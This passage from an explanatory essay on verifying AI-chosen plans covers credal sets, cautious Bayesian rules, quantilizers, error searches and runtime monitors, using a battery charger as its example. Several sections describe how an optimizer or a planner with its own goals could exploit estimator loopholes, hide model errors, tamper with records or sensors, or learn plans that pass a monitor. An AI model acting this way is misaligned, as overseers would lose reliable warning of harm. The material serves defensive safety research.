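Intervals treat every allowed outcome as if it might happen every time, which is too strict for rare faults. Suppose a pack has 100 cells, each with at most a one in 10,000 chance of a manufacturing defect. A model that only lists possibilities has to allow for all 100 cells being defective, and perhaps no useful schedule is safe for such a pack. With a single probability distribution, the engineers would have to decide how defects are related. If they assume independence, the chance that all 100 cells are defective is at most $10^{-400}$, but a bad batch of material could easily make the whole pack defective.

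A credal set is a set of probability distributions, normally a convex one, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of its members. Here, the engineers could include every distribution in which each cell has at most a one in 10,000 chance of a defect, whatever the relation between cells. The chance of at least one defect is then at most 1%, and the chance that all 100 cells are defective is at most one in 10,000. For a credal set $K$, the verifier reports the worst case,

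$$\overline{P}(\text{harm}) = \max_{p \in K}\, p(\text{harm})$$

If $K$ contains the true distribution for every plan, the real probability of harm never exceeds this figure, no matter how the optimizer chose the plan.

In the same summary of Dalrymple's early plan that warned about adversarial pressure on the theorem, Nate Soares wrote that much of the plan depends on this step. The set must cover enough worst cases that, for any plan by which a hostile AI hopes to cause harm, some model in the set predicts the harm. It must also use enough probability that reasonable plans still pass. A pure worst-case standard would be useless, because no charging schedule would pass if the verifier had to guard against every physically possible coincidence. For example, heat flows from a hot cell to cooler liquid because of the average motion of countless molecules, but the laws of motion don't strictly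 rule out a freak run of collisions that sends it back.

Soares argued that if these sets can serve both purposes, it should be possible to show this with a much smaller example, ideally a toy problem in which only visibly restrained plans pass. Dalrymple agreed and planned to demonstrate it.

Convexity doesn't help with the first job, because if every original model gives a plan a 0% chance of harm, so does every average of them. Someone therefore has to write at least one model in which the harm can occur. For the charger, that means a model with side reactions.

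### Human behaviour and open worlds

The hardest test for this remedy is a plan that affects people's minds. The challenge under Ammann's post was to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. It has received only the rough answer described earlier, that we assume people can withstand some number of hostile bits from an AI. The commenter who suggested this listed further problems with it. A thousand hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, so one limit isn't enough. Drugs and diseases also affect the mind, so a separate proof would have to cover the physical surroundings.

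The underlying difficulty is a shortage of useful intermediate assumptions. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, no message that matters can pass. If the model assumes that a 100-bit message is harmless, it relies on a claim about people that nobody knows how to test safely. Chemistry provided a 40-watt limit for heating, but psychology has no comparable limit.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, makes the objection more general. He writes that safety in an open world, where things can happen that nobody has listed in advance, can't be proved because it "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible". Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A credal set doesn't have to quantify it perfectly, since the set may exaggerate the uncertainty as long as it contains the truth. But this includes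 the truth about events that nobody has thought of, and Dietterich is right that no calculation can guarantee that the set contains it.

Ammann replies that a specification can list states to avoid in a particular setting instead of defining safety in general. This makes the specification easier to write but doesn't answer Dietterich, because the model still has to predict whether a plan leads to one of those states. A better answer is that Ammann limits the approach's scope, considering it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out. If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, about 10,000 kettles will be on, give or take a few hundred. An engineer can put sound limits on that number without modelling individual people. However, if the plan sends every household the same price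 signal, they may all respond together, and the averaging then fails for the same reason as any other relation that the plan disturbs.

Engineers can also reduce how much of the world the proof has to describe. In a comment under the same post, a co-author of the framework paper says that a biosafety board would approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. The co-author denies that anyone proposed a machine that works out which sequences are dangerous. The board's judgment then becomes part of the trusted base, and nobody can use the machine to make a new medicine until the board has approved the sequence. Moon and Varshney's 2026 proof about PocketFlow similarly restricts an AI's requests without predicting their effects.

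### Weighing many hypotheses cautiously

Engineers often have several plausible models and no hard limit that covers them all. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule the member who is right. Acting on the most alarming opinion is safe but lets any member block an action, however implausible their theory, so the committee should consider only members whose theories are plausible enough given the evidence.

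The evidence determines each theory's posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The rule ranks theories by posterior and keeps those whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and everything ranked above it. Call the theories it keeps $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$, and the true theory $\tau^*$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

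$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

at every time and for every action and situation $x$.

The proof bounds the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls far below its prior. When the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior doesn't increase on average, so the chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. In the same way, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 100. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior therefore never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, and the rule never discards it. The highest risk among the theories the rule keeps is then at least the true risk.

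This bound helps against Goodhart effects because it covers all actions at once. The chance that it fails is $\delta$ however many schedules the optimizer considers, whereas a margin for ordinary errors has to grow with the number of candidates.

Suppose the engineers assign a prior of 90% to the theory that heating follows the square of the current, and 10% to the theory that side reactions start at 200 amperes. Both theories predict the same temperatures up to 180 amperes, so logs from ordinary sessions can't change these probabilities, however many the engineers add. Averaged over both theories, the schedule that starts at 233 amperes has a 10% chance of overheating a cell. With a $\delta$ of 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, so the cautious rule keeps the second theory and treats the schedule as certain to overheat the cell. The rule protects against causal errors in the same way, by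 keeping theories that fit the old data equally well but predict different results when the plan opens a valve.

All this requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. If the engineers never thought of side reactions, the schedule would be safe according to the only surviving theory. When the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it, as Bengio and colleagues note. Closeness is measured on the data already seen, which is the problem Xu and colleagues analysed in 2026 for misspecified models. The engineers must also choose $\alpha$ without knowing the prior of the true theory. If they spread the prior evenly over a million theories, a $\delta$ of 1% requires an $\alpha$ below $10^{-8}$, and an $\alpha$ this small keeps many far-fetched theories.

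Bengio and colleagues tested how much this caution limits an agent's performance in a small simulated game. The agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and a hidden list of ten binary numbers determines the rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. The 1,024 possible lists have equal priors, so the true list is among the candidates by construction. A 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ below 0.00005.

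Over 10,000 episodes, values of $\alpha$ near zero prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every action, so the agent earned little. Values near 1 rejected few actions and allowed frequent explosions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the rule usually underestimated that chance if $\alpha$ was high. With intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this game, few values of $\alpha$ gave both a strong guarantee and useful behaviour.

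In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic asked how anyone would do anything if they were cautious over a million models. A defender answered that models can disagree about details and still agree about what matters. A random building may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. Likewise, a thousand battery models could all predict different temperatures at 100 amperes, but if every prediction were below 60 °C, the cautious rule would allow that current.

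The critic also doubted that Bayesian methods offer much beyond training several neural networks and comparing them. Networks trained on the same data can all learn the same false pattern, such as recognizing tanks by whether the photograph shows day or night. A Bayesian method with similar prior assumptions would give weight to the same pattern. The defender conceded this but thought that a Bayesian method might represent many alternatives more efficiently and make guarantees easier to prove. The critic's point is stronger for an assessor, because the theorem protects only against errors that some theory on the list avoids.

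The bound also assumes exact probabilities, but a practical system would estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how developers could ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the estimator. If it has, the Goodhart effect remains, but in the risk estimate instead of the world model.

Faulty records raise another problem. While thermometers work properly, the theory that they show the true temperature and the theory that they miss short bursts of heat predict the same readings. Once they miss a burst, the data contain only the recorded temperature, so the posterior shifts towards the theory that no overheating took place. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself. An AI could then avoid causing the first incident if both theories are still under consideration beforehand.

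### Capping the objective

Besides improving the model, developers can reduce optimization pressure by asking the AI for less. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a plan can satisfy the specification completely, which rules out scores without an upper limit. Dalrymple would also cap the probability of success that the AI aims for at perhaps 98%. In an uncertain world, an AI told to maximize that probability could always raise it a little further by gaining more power, whereas an AI with the cap has no more reason to do so once it reaches 98%.

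For the charger, the engineers can ask for any certified schedule that takes at most 740 seconds. This removes the reason to open at 233 amperes, though charging may take up to 45 seconds longer. The 695-second schedule that opens at 233 amperes still qualifies, so a cap works best together with the earlier rule of taking the certified schedule closest to an ordinary logged one.

In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of "risk-averse AI" describes a milder version, in which each additional gain is worth less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI still maximizes, but it has less reason to gamble for very large gains. This may help with an AI's own ambitions, but it wouldn't help when the world model wrongly predicts that a schedule is free of risk.

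### Sampling from trusted plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit selection that also limits harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts with a trusted distribution over plans, such as the schedules that experienced engineers write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. It imitates the engineers when $q$ is 1 and becomes an ordinary optimizer restricted to plans they might have written as $q$ approaches zero.

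Let $D(P)$ be the probability of plan $P$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(P)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but the best fraction $q$ and scaling up the rest multiplies no plan's probability by more than $1/q$:

$$Q(P) \le \frac{D(P)}{q}$$

Let $c(P)$ be the expected harm from plan $P$, which can't be negative. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_P Q(P)\,c(P) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_P D(P)\,c(P) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}$$

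If a plan drawn from the trusted distribution causes harm with probability 0.00001 and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's plan causes harm with probability at most 0.001. This bound doesn't depend on the scores, so it holds no matter how wrong the world model is about them. Quantilizing also limits the distribution-shift factor $C$, from the discussion of rarely tested conditions, to at most $1/q$, provided the tests used the trusted distribution. A $q$ of 0.01 allows the planner about 6.6 bits of influence, measured as in the earlier limit.

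Picking the best of $N$ plans drawn at random from the trusted distribution has a similar guarantee. The chosen plan can be harmful only if at least one of the $N$ plans is, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the base rate. This bound doesn't apply to a search that goes beyond random draws from that distribution.

Suppose the engineers' own schedules take 900 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 45 seconds and a normal distribution. If one in 100,000 of them harms a cell, the trade-off looks like this:

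| Fraction $q$ | Average charging time | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 s | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 821 s | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 780 s | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 748 s | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 722 s | 0.1 |

Each tenfold cut in $q$ multiplies the limit on the chance of harm by ten but saves less time than the one before. The engineers can also estimate the base rate with ordinary tests, without exploring every region that an unrestricted optimizer might reach. If 3,000 schedules drawn at random from the trusted distribution cause no harm, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below 0.001. With a $q$ of 0.1, the selected schedule then has at most about a 1% chance of causing harm.

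The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. If 1% of trusted plans are harmful, a $q$ of 0.01 gives a limit of 100%, which is no protection. A supplier who writes some of the "trusted" schedules could hide fast but destructive ones among them, and selecting for speed would pick those first. A base rate measured with the old pump may also be wrong for the new one, so quantilizing doesn't remove causal errors.

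A deeper problem is that useful plans may be rare. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers sampling plans from a model of a good human. A single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Suppose a fraction $u$ of trusted plans is useful and a fraction $h$ is harmful. A quantilizer can reliably return a useful plan only if $q$ is not much larger than $u$, so the limit on the probability of harm is roughly $h/u$. If $u$ is one in a million and $h$ is one in 100,000, the limit exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The method gives real protection only when harmful plans are much rarer than useful ones.

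*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking the model to imitate an unusually capable good person. This makes useful plans more common but also changes the trusted distribution. If one person in 1,000 is that capable, restricting the distribution to them can itself multiply the share of harmful plans by up to 1,000, so the developers would need to measure the base rate again.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. Suppose a battery fails only if two charges in a row follow a certain pattern, and each trusted schedule has a one in 1,000 chance of following it. For two independent trusted schedules, the chance of failure is one in a million. If the charger quantilizes each schedule separately with a $q$ of 0.01, the chance that each follows the pattern can rise to 10%, and the chance of failure to 1%, 10,000 times the original. Developers can avoid this by quantilizing the whole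 sequence of charges as one plan, but good sequences are much rarer in the trusted distribution than good single schedules.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which kinds of error the bound covers. Carey divides a plan's true value into the stated score and an unstated part, such as the wear on a battery. If trusted plans lose at most $k$ on the unstated part on average, and that part can never be positive, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$. But if the unstated part can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee. For example, if half the trusted plans gain 100 on the unstated part and half lose 100, the average is zero, but the plans with the best scores could all be ones that lose 100. The certificate avoids this problem because it concerns the probability of harm, which can't be negative.

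Carey also considers systems that maximize a weighted sum of the score and closeness to human examples. These systems resemble quantilizers, but they may choose an action that no human would ever take, in which case the loss has no limit. Penalizing distance from the human examples therefore can't replace sampling from them.

Carey's experiments were less encouraging than the theory. In three simulated control tasks and games with faulty scores, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the score. In the task with a hopping robot, the quantilizer with a $q$ of 0.01 also did much better than imitation. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in a pinball game, the only task that met the guarantee's conditions. The theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, while the experiments used error-prone neural networks trained to imitate the best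 human examples. The contributor to Forethought's newsletter considers training a quantilizer an open problem. Better prediction could even make it harder, because a model that predicts exactly what an engineer would do in a given situation offers only one plan to choose from.

### Searching for the model's errors first

Before anyone relies on the world model, the engineers can also use an optimizer to search for its errors. This search maximizes the real peak temperature minus the predicted one, instead of minimizing charging time. It can reveal errors of every kind, provided the tests on real cells use the same pump, valves and instruments as the charger, and someone has checked those instruments independently.

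The search has to be large compared with the planner's. Suppose the planner considers $N$ schedules, the engineers test $n$ schedules from the same source, and the errors are independent. The largest error of all is equally likely to belong to any of the $N + n$ schedules, so the chance that the planner's choice has a larger error than anything the engineers saw is at most

$$\frac{N}{N+n}$$

This holds for any continuous distribution of errors, including heavy-tailed ones. With equal numbers of tests and schedules, the limit is 50%. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 tests for every schedule the planner considers. If the engineers run 1,000 tests and the planner considers a million schedules, the limit is 99.9%.

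The engineers can't run random tests on that scale, so they need a directed search. They have an advantage over a planner that finds errors only as a by-product of optimizing for speed, because they can search for errors directly. They can run most of the search in a detailed simulation of the cell's chemistry, then test the worst schedules on real cells. But the simulation can only reveal effects that it includes, so they should reserve some of the real-cell tests for schedules that it predicts are harmless.

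AI systems found flaws in Lean and Rocq within months, which suggests that AI makes such searches much easier. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues had success with training on small worst-case changes, which also supports deliberate searching. For errors and gaps in the written model, Ammann's post proposes AI assistants that suggest counterexamples they expect to surprise the human experts.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the testers may have missed a serious error. The engineers can measure how good the testers are by planting known errors in a simulated battery and counting how many the testers find. Suppose the chance of a serious error was 50% before the search. If the testers find 90% of planted errors, a search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If they find only half, it lowers the chance to 33%. These figures apply only to errors like the planted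 ones, which somebody has already imagined.

The planner is a natural choice to search for errors because it has the same abilities as the system that will later choose the schedules. But a planner with its own goal could hide the errors most useful to that goal, so the engineers should also use a separately trained system and reward each system for finding errors that the other missed.

When a search finds an error, correcting the equation at one point is usually not enough. If cells produce 20 extra watts at 210 amperes, the engineers could add 20 watts at that current, but the next search may find 25 at 215. Widening the interval for the whole range above 180 amperes covers errors that nobody has found yet. It also gives the next search a clear target, because a single reliable measurement outside the interval would show that the model is unsound. A claim about probabilities is harder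 to refute. One failure is compatible with the claim that a pump fails in at most one charge in 10,000, so the engineers would need tens of thousands of charges to check it.

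## Monitoring the model's assumptions during operation

No search before deployment can find faults that develop afterwards, such as a worn pump or an ageing cell. To handle these, the engineers can add a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model while the charger is running and triggers a fallback when they disagree. A monitor also lets the engineers assume less. The induction argument for staying in a region needs a model that is sound at every state in that region, but with a monitor the model only has to be right at the steps the charger actually takes, as long as the fallback works when the model is wrong.

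### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The method in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether each observed step is one that the verified model allows, so it can raise an alarm while the system is still safe. Mitsch and Platzer reject the more obvious design, which monitors the safety limit itself, because it reacts too late. Such a monitor would switch the charger off at 60 °C, when the cell is already too hot.

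Their running example is a water tank that must never hold more than an amount $m$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller measures the amount of water $x$ and sets the flow $f$, which is negative when the tank drains. If the next measurement comes $t$ seconds later and gives $x_{\text{new}}$, the monitor checks that

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon, \qquad x,\ x_{\text{new}} \ge 0$$

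The first condition limits the inflow so that the tank can't overflow before the next measurement. The second compares the real water level with the predicted one.

A theorem prover derives these conditions from the model by trying to prove that some run of the model leads from the old measurement to the new one. This is false for most pairs of measurements, so the proof cannot be completed, and it leaves an arithmetic condition on the two measurements unproved. The monitor checks this condition during operation. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in an allowed state and every pair of successive measurements passes, then every measured state is reachable in the verified model and therefore safe. The theorem assumes that the measurements are correct and that any other quantity the proof depends on stays constant.

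The method combines three monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect, a model monitor checks the physical result afterwards, and a prediction monitor checks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next measurement. Without a limit on the disturbance, the fallback can't be guaranteed to keep the system safe. In a simulation of a tank measured every two seconds, the controller monitor blocked an unsafe inflow at 4 seconds. An unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

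Mitsch and Platzer also applied the method to models of cars, trains and a ground robot. For four of their models, the newer of their two tools derived controller monitors automatically in under 24 seconds, and the largest of these monitors had 163 arithmetic and logical operations. Monitors that also check the physics were harder to produce. The one for a car obeying speed limits had 19,850 operations, and deriving it took hundreds of manual steps.

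Real measurements never match an equation exactly, so the monitor needs some tolerance, and the proof has to allow for it. Suppose the charger's thermometers are accurate to 0.05 °C and report once a second. The measured change between two readings can then be wrong by 0.1 °C, and a monitor that tolerates this error could miss up to 100 watts of extra heat. Over a twelve-minute charge, that could warm a cell by more than 50 °C. The engineers should therefore also compare each reading with a prediction made at the start of the charge, because small deviations from that prediction add up until the monitor can detect them.

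### What a learner does when the model fails

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer used these monitors to restrict a system that learns by trial and error. While the model monitor passes, the learner can choose only actions that the proof covers, so if the model is accurate, every state it reaches is safe, even during training. When the monitor fails, the learner may take any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the verified actions.

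They tested this on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another without hitting or losing it. The table gives the outcomes from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps. In the disturbed simulation, the distance between the cars had a 5% chance of suddenly shrinking by two units.

| Simulation | Learner | Crashes | Loses the lead car | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
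| Matches the model | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Unrestricted | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | Unrestricted | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restriction prevented nearly all crashes, but the restricted learner still lost the lead car from 96% of the starting positions. Neither learner was good at the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a strong optimizer would do under the same restriction.

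If unverified actions earn more reward, a strong optimizer might learn to steer towards conditions in which the monitor fails, because that lifts the restriction. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model, which removes some of this incentive. With disturbances at a rate of 50%, crashes fell from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

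*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of models. The learner takes only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and discards a model when observations contradict it. In a cruise-control test where an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration, this method had no crashes over 1,000 training episodes, while the earlier method had 204. Like the cautious Bayesian rule, the proof requires the set to contain an accurate model.

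The learner can also choose safe actions that help it tell the models apart. For the charger, the set could contain the earlier models with and without side reactions above 200 amperes. Under both models, a cell that starts at 40 °C stays well below the limit during a ten-second pulse at 205 amperes, but it warms by an extra 0.2 °C if side reactions occur. But if the thermometer doesn't detect the extra warming, the charger will discard the model with side reactions, which was the one protecting the cell.

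### Backup controllers and expiring approvals

A monitor is useful only if the system has something safe to switch to. In the simplex architecture, an unverified controller runs the system while a trusted decision module checks that a verified backup controller could still recover. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors can do the decision module's job and also check the physical behaviour against the model.

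*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds further commands that would bring the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, this could mean pulling over and stopping. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier. As long as the first stored sequence is safe and the decision module is correct, the module always has a safe sequence to follow, however bad the two controllers are.

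In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, this design kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, where the required distance was 1,500. With four aircraft, the original collision-avoidance system kept them 5,342 feet apart, and the new design only 1,600. The new design interferes as little as possible, so the main controller can use up almost the whole margin. The required distance therefore has to include room for model error. The 1,500-foot requirement did, since a near mid-air collision means a horizontal distance below 500 feet.

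Mehmood and colleagues' safety theorem assumes an accurate system model. The decision module can allow only for disturbances within stated limits, by computing every state they could lead to, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. An alarm that the model is wrong therefore also casts doubt on a backup checked in the same model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that one faulty sensor or model can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

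The backup should therefore rely on as little of the model as possible. The earlier charging rule fell back to 105 amperes, which keeps warming a cell whose resistance has risen by 20%. Cutting the current completely works at any resistance, unless the cell's reactions already produce heat faster than the coolant removes it.

Developers can also approve a plan for a limited time and then require a new check. Suppose the charger's certificate allows for 5% more heating than the equation predicts, and fast charging raises a cell's resistance by at most 1% every 100 charges. If nothing else uses up the allowance, the approval has to expire within 500 charges. The engineers then measure the resistance again, correct the equation and rerun the checker, which would give the same result as before if they used the old resistance.

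An approval must also leave the system in a state from which it can stop safely. A ten-second approval that only required every cell to stay below 60 °C could end with a cell at 59.9 °C and heating up. A charger can simply stop when its approval expires, but an aircraft needs somewhere to fly while it waits for the next approval.

In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann gives monitoring two roles. The first is an additional layer of defence, in which software checks observations against the world model and shows people any anomalies that might affect safety. The second is in automated systems, where a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. In this role, the proof must also cover the monitor's delays and blind spots.

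### Detecting the error in time

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to imperfect sensors. It finds that, within the model, the system can recover from a violation of the model if the fallback acts as soon as the violation starts, but a real charger takes several seconds to react.

Suppose a fault makes a cell heat up 0.5 °C per second faster than predicted. The monitor takes 4 seconds to detect this and the charger takes 3 seconds to shut down, so the cell ends up 3.5 °C hotter than predicted. If the engineers certified the schedule against 57 °C, the cell could reach 60.5 °C, and the 3 °C margin has failed. In general, if the deviation grows at speed $v$, the margin $m$ is large enough only if

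$$v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{stop}}) < m$$

The engineers could widen the margin to 4 °C, or halve the shutdown time to 1.5 seconds, which would lower the overshoot to 2.75 °C. They have to calculate the overshoot from the fastest rate at which the deviation could grow during the delay, because a reaction that heats a cell often accelerates as the cell gets hotter.

The detection time itself depends on the speed. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a cell is 1 °C hotter than predicted, and the thermometer lags by 2 seconds. At 0.5 °C per second, the deviation takes 2 seconds to reach 1 °C, which together with the lag gives the 4 seconds above. The overshoot is therefore

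$$1 + v\,(2 + 3)$$

The 20 watts from the side reactions heat a cell by only 0.02 °C per second, so the overshoot is just 1.1 °C even though detection takes almost a minute. A deviation of 0.5 °C per second would require 500 watts, perhaps from a short circuit inside the cell.

### Which Goodhart effects a monitor catches

A monitor is a good defence against the regressional effect if the deviations are slow. Without one, the margin had to grow with the number of schedules tried, and heavy-tailed errors made it too wide to use. With this monitor, a deviation no faster than 0.1 °C per second causes an overshoot of at most 1.5 °C, regardless of how many schedules the optimizer tried or how the errors are distributed, but the monitor also means that the charger will sometimes stop before the battery reaches 80%.

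Slow extremal errors are also easy to catch. The schedule that opens at 233 amperes triggers the side reactions immediately, so the monitor raises an alarm within a minute, when the cell is at about 32 °C. A monitor that only checked the 60 °C limit would not have reacted until near the end of the charge. An abrupt change of regime is much harder to catch in time, because heat can build up faster than the charger can shut down, or keep building up after the current stops.

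Whether the monitor detects a causal error depends on what the sensors measure. If the pump is idling, the cells warm up faster than predicted and the monitor detects the difference. But when the charger diverted coolant towards the thermometer, the reading matched the prediction while the far cells overheated, so the monitor would have detected no error. In the adversarial case, the supplier's pulses were too short to register on the thermometers that produced the logs, and a monitor that uses the same thermometers will miss them too.

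Monitoring also comes too late for irreversible harm. If charging a battery cell deposits lithium and ruins the cell before its temperature deviates from the model's prediction, shutting down doesn't repair it. Similarly, once people have read a manipulative message, detecting its effect on them doesn't give the developers a safe fallback. Plans that could cause such harm need a guarantee that holds before they start.

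### Monitoring learned world models

A learned model predicts its own internal summary of the next camera image, which makes it harder to say what counts as a violation of its assumptions. One common approach trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed in *When World Models Lie* how this can fail. They trained models of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The models had all learned the old speed, so they still agreed when the car hit an obstacle.

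Cao and Bansal's monitor measures the prediction error directly at each step by comparing the predicted summary with one computed from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and evaluates an action by the worst case within that radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the backup controller steered the car away in time.

They also tested four methods in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The runs replayed recorded movements, half of which would have missed the bin without intervention. When the camera images arrived late, the new method prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. In a simulated task, another method had the fewest failures when the model and the observations no longer matched, but it classified so many states as unsafe that the arm often stalled.

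Cao and Bansal say that their method doesn't formally guarantee safety. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With their simulation settings, the error could exceed the radius in up to 47% of 100 steps under this limit, which itself holds with only 95% confidence. A single such step could cause an accident. The summary computed from the new image also depends partly on the model's prediction, so the comparison isn't fully independent of the model.

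Prediction errors also can't reveal a broken assumption if the model leaves that assumption out. Zou therefore argues that an autonomous car must keep checking visibility and sensor quality on the road. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether the observations are recent, the model applies, and the backup is still feasible. It would put these checks in a safety filter separate from the world model, so that the filter can reject an action even when the model predicts it to be harmless.

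### When plans are selected to pass the monitor

A monitor that works well in tests can become useless once an optimizer selects plans that don't trigger it, because the absence of an alarm is then another measure being optimized. Suppose 1,000 candidate schedules are dangerous and the monitor would detect 950 of them. The developers run every candidate through a set of tests, discard those that raise an alarm, and choose the fastest of the rest. The 50 dangerous schedules left after the discard are the ones the monitor can't detect, so its detection rate for dangerous schedules falls from 95% to zero.

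The same thing can happen during training. Fulton and Platzer converted the monitor's yes-or-no output into a distance from the modelled states and rewarded their learner for reducing it. That was harmless in their simulator, where the learner and the monitor could observe the complete state. But a learner that controlled the charger's valves could reduce the same distance by cooling the thermometer.

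Developers still need to use alarms to reject bad plans and correct the model, even though this selects for plans that the monitor misses. To limit the damage, they can keep a second monitor with different sensors and never use its results to choose plans or train the optimizer. If the second monitor raises an alarm, they should stop and investigate the cause. If they just reran the optimizer to get another plan, they would start selecting for plans that the second monitor misses too.

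Placing a monitor's sensors at random also makes it harder to exploit. Suppose a charging schedule overheats 10 of a pack's 100 cells. If engineers put thermometers on five cells chosen at random after the schedule is fixed, there is a 42% chance that at least one of those cells is overheating. If they choose five cells again for each of ten test charges, the chance of finding an overheating cell at least once is above 99%. The engineers should run these charges on test packs behind a blast shield, since the monitor may find the hot cells only after several of them have failed.
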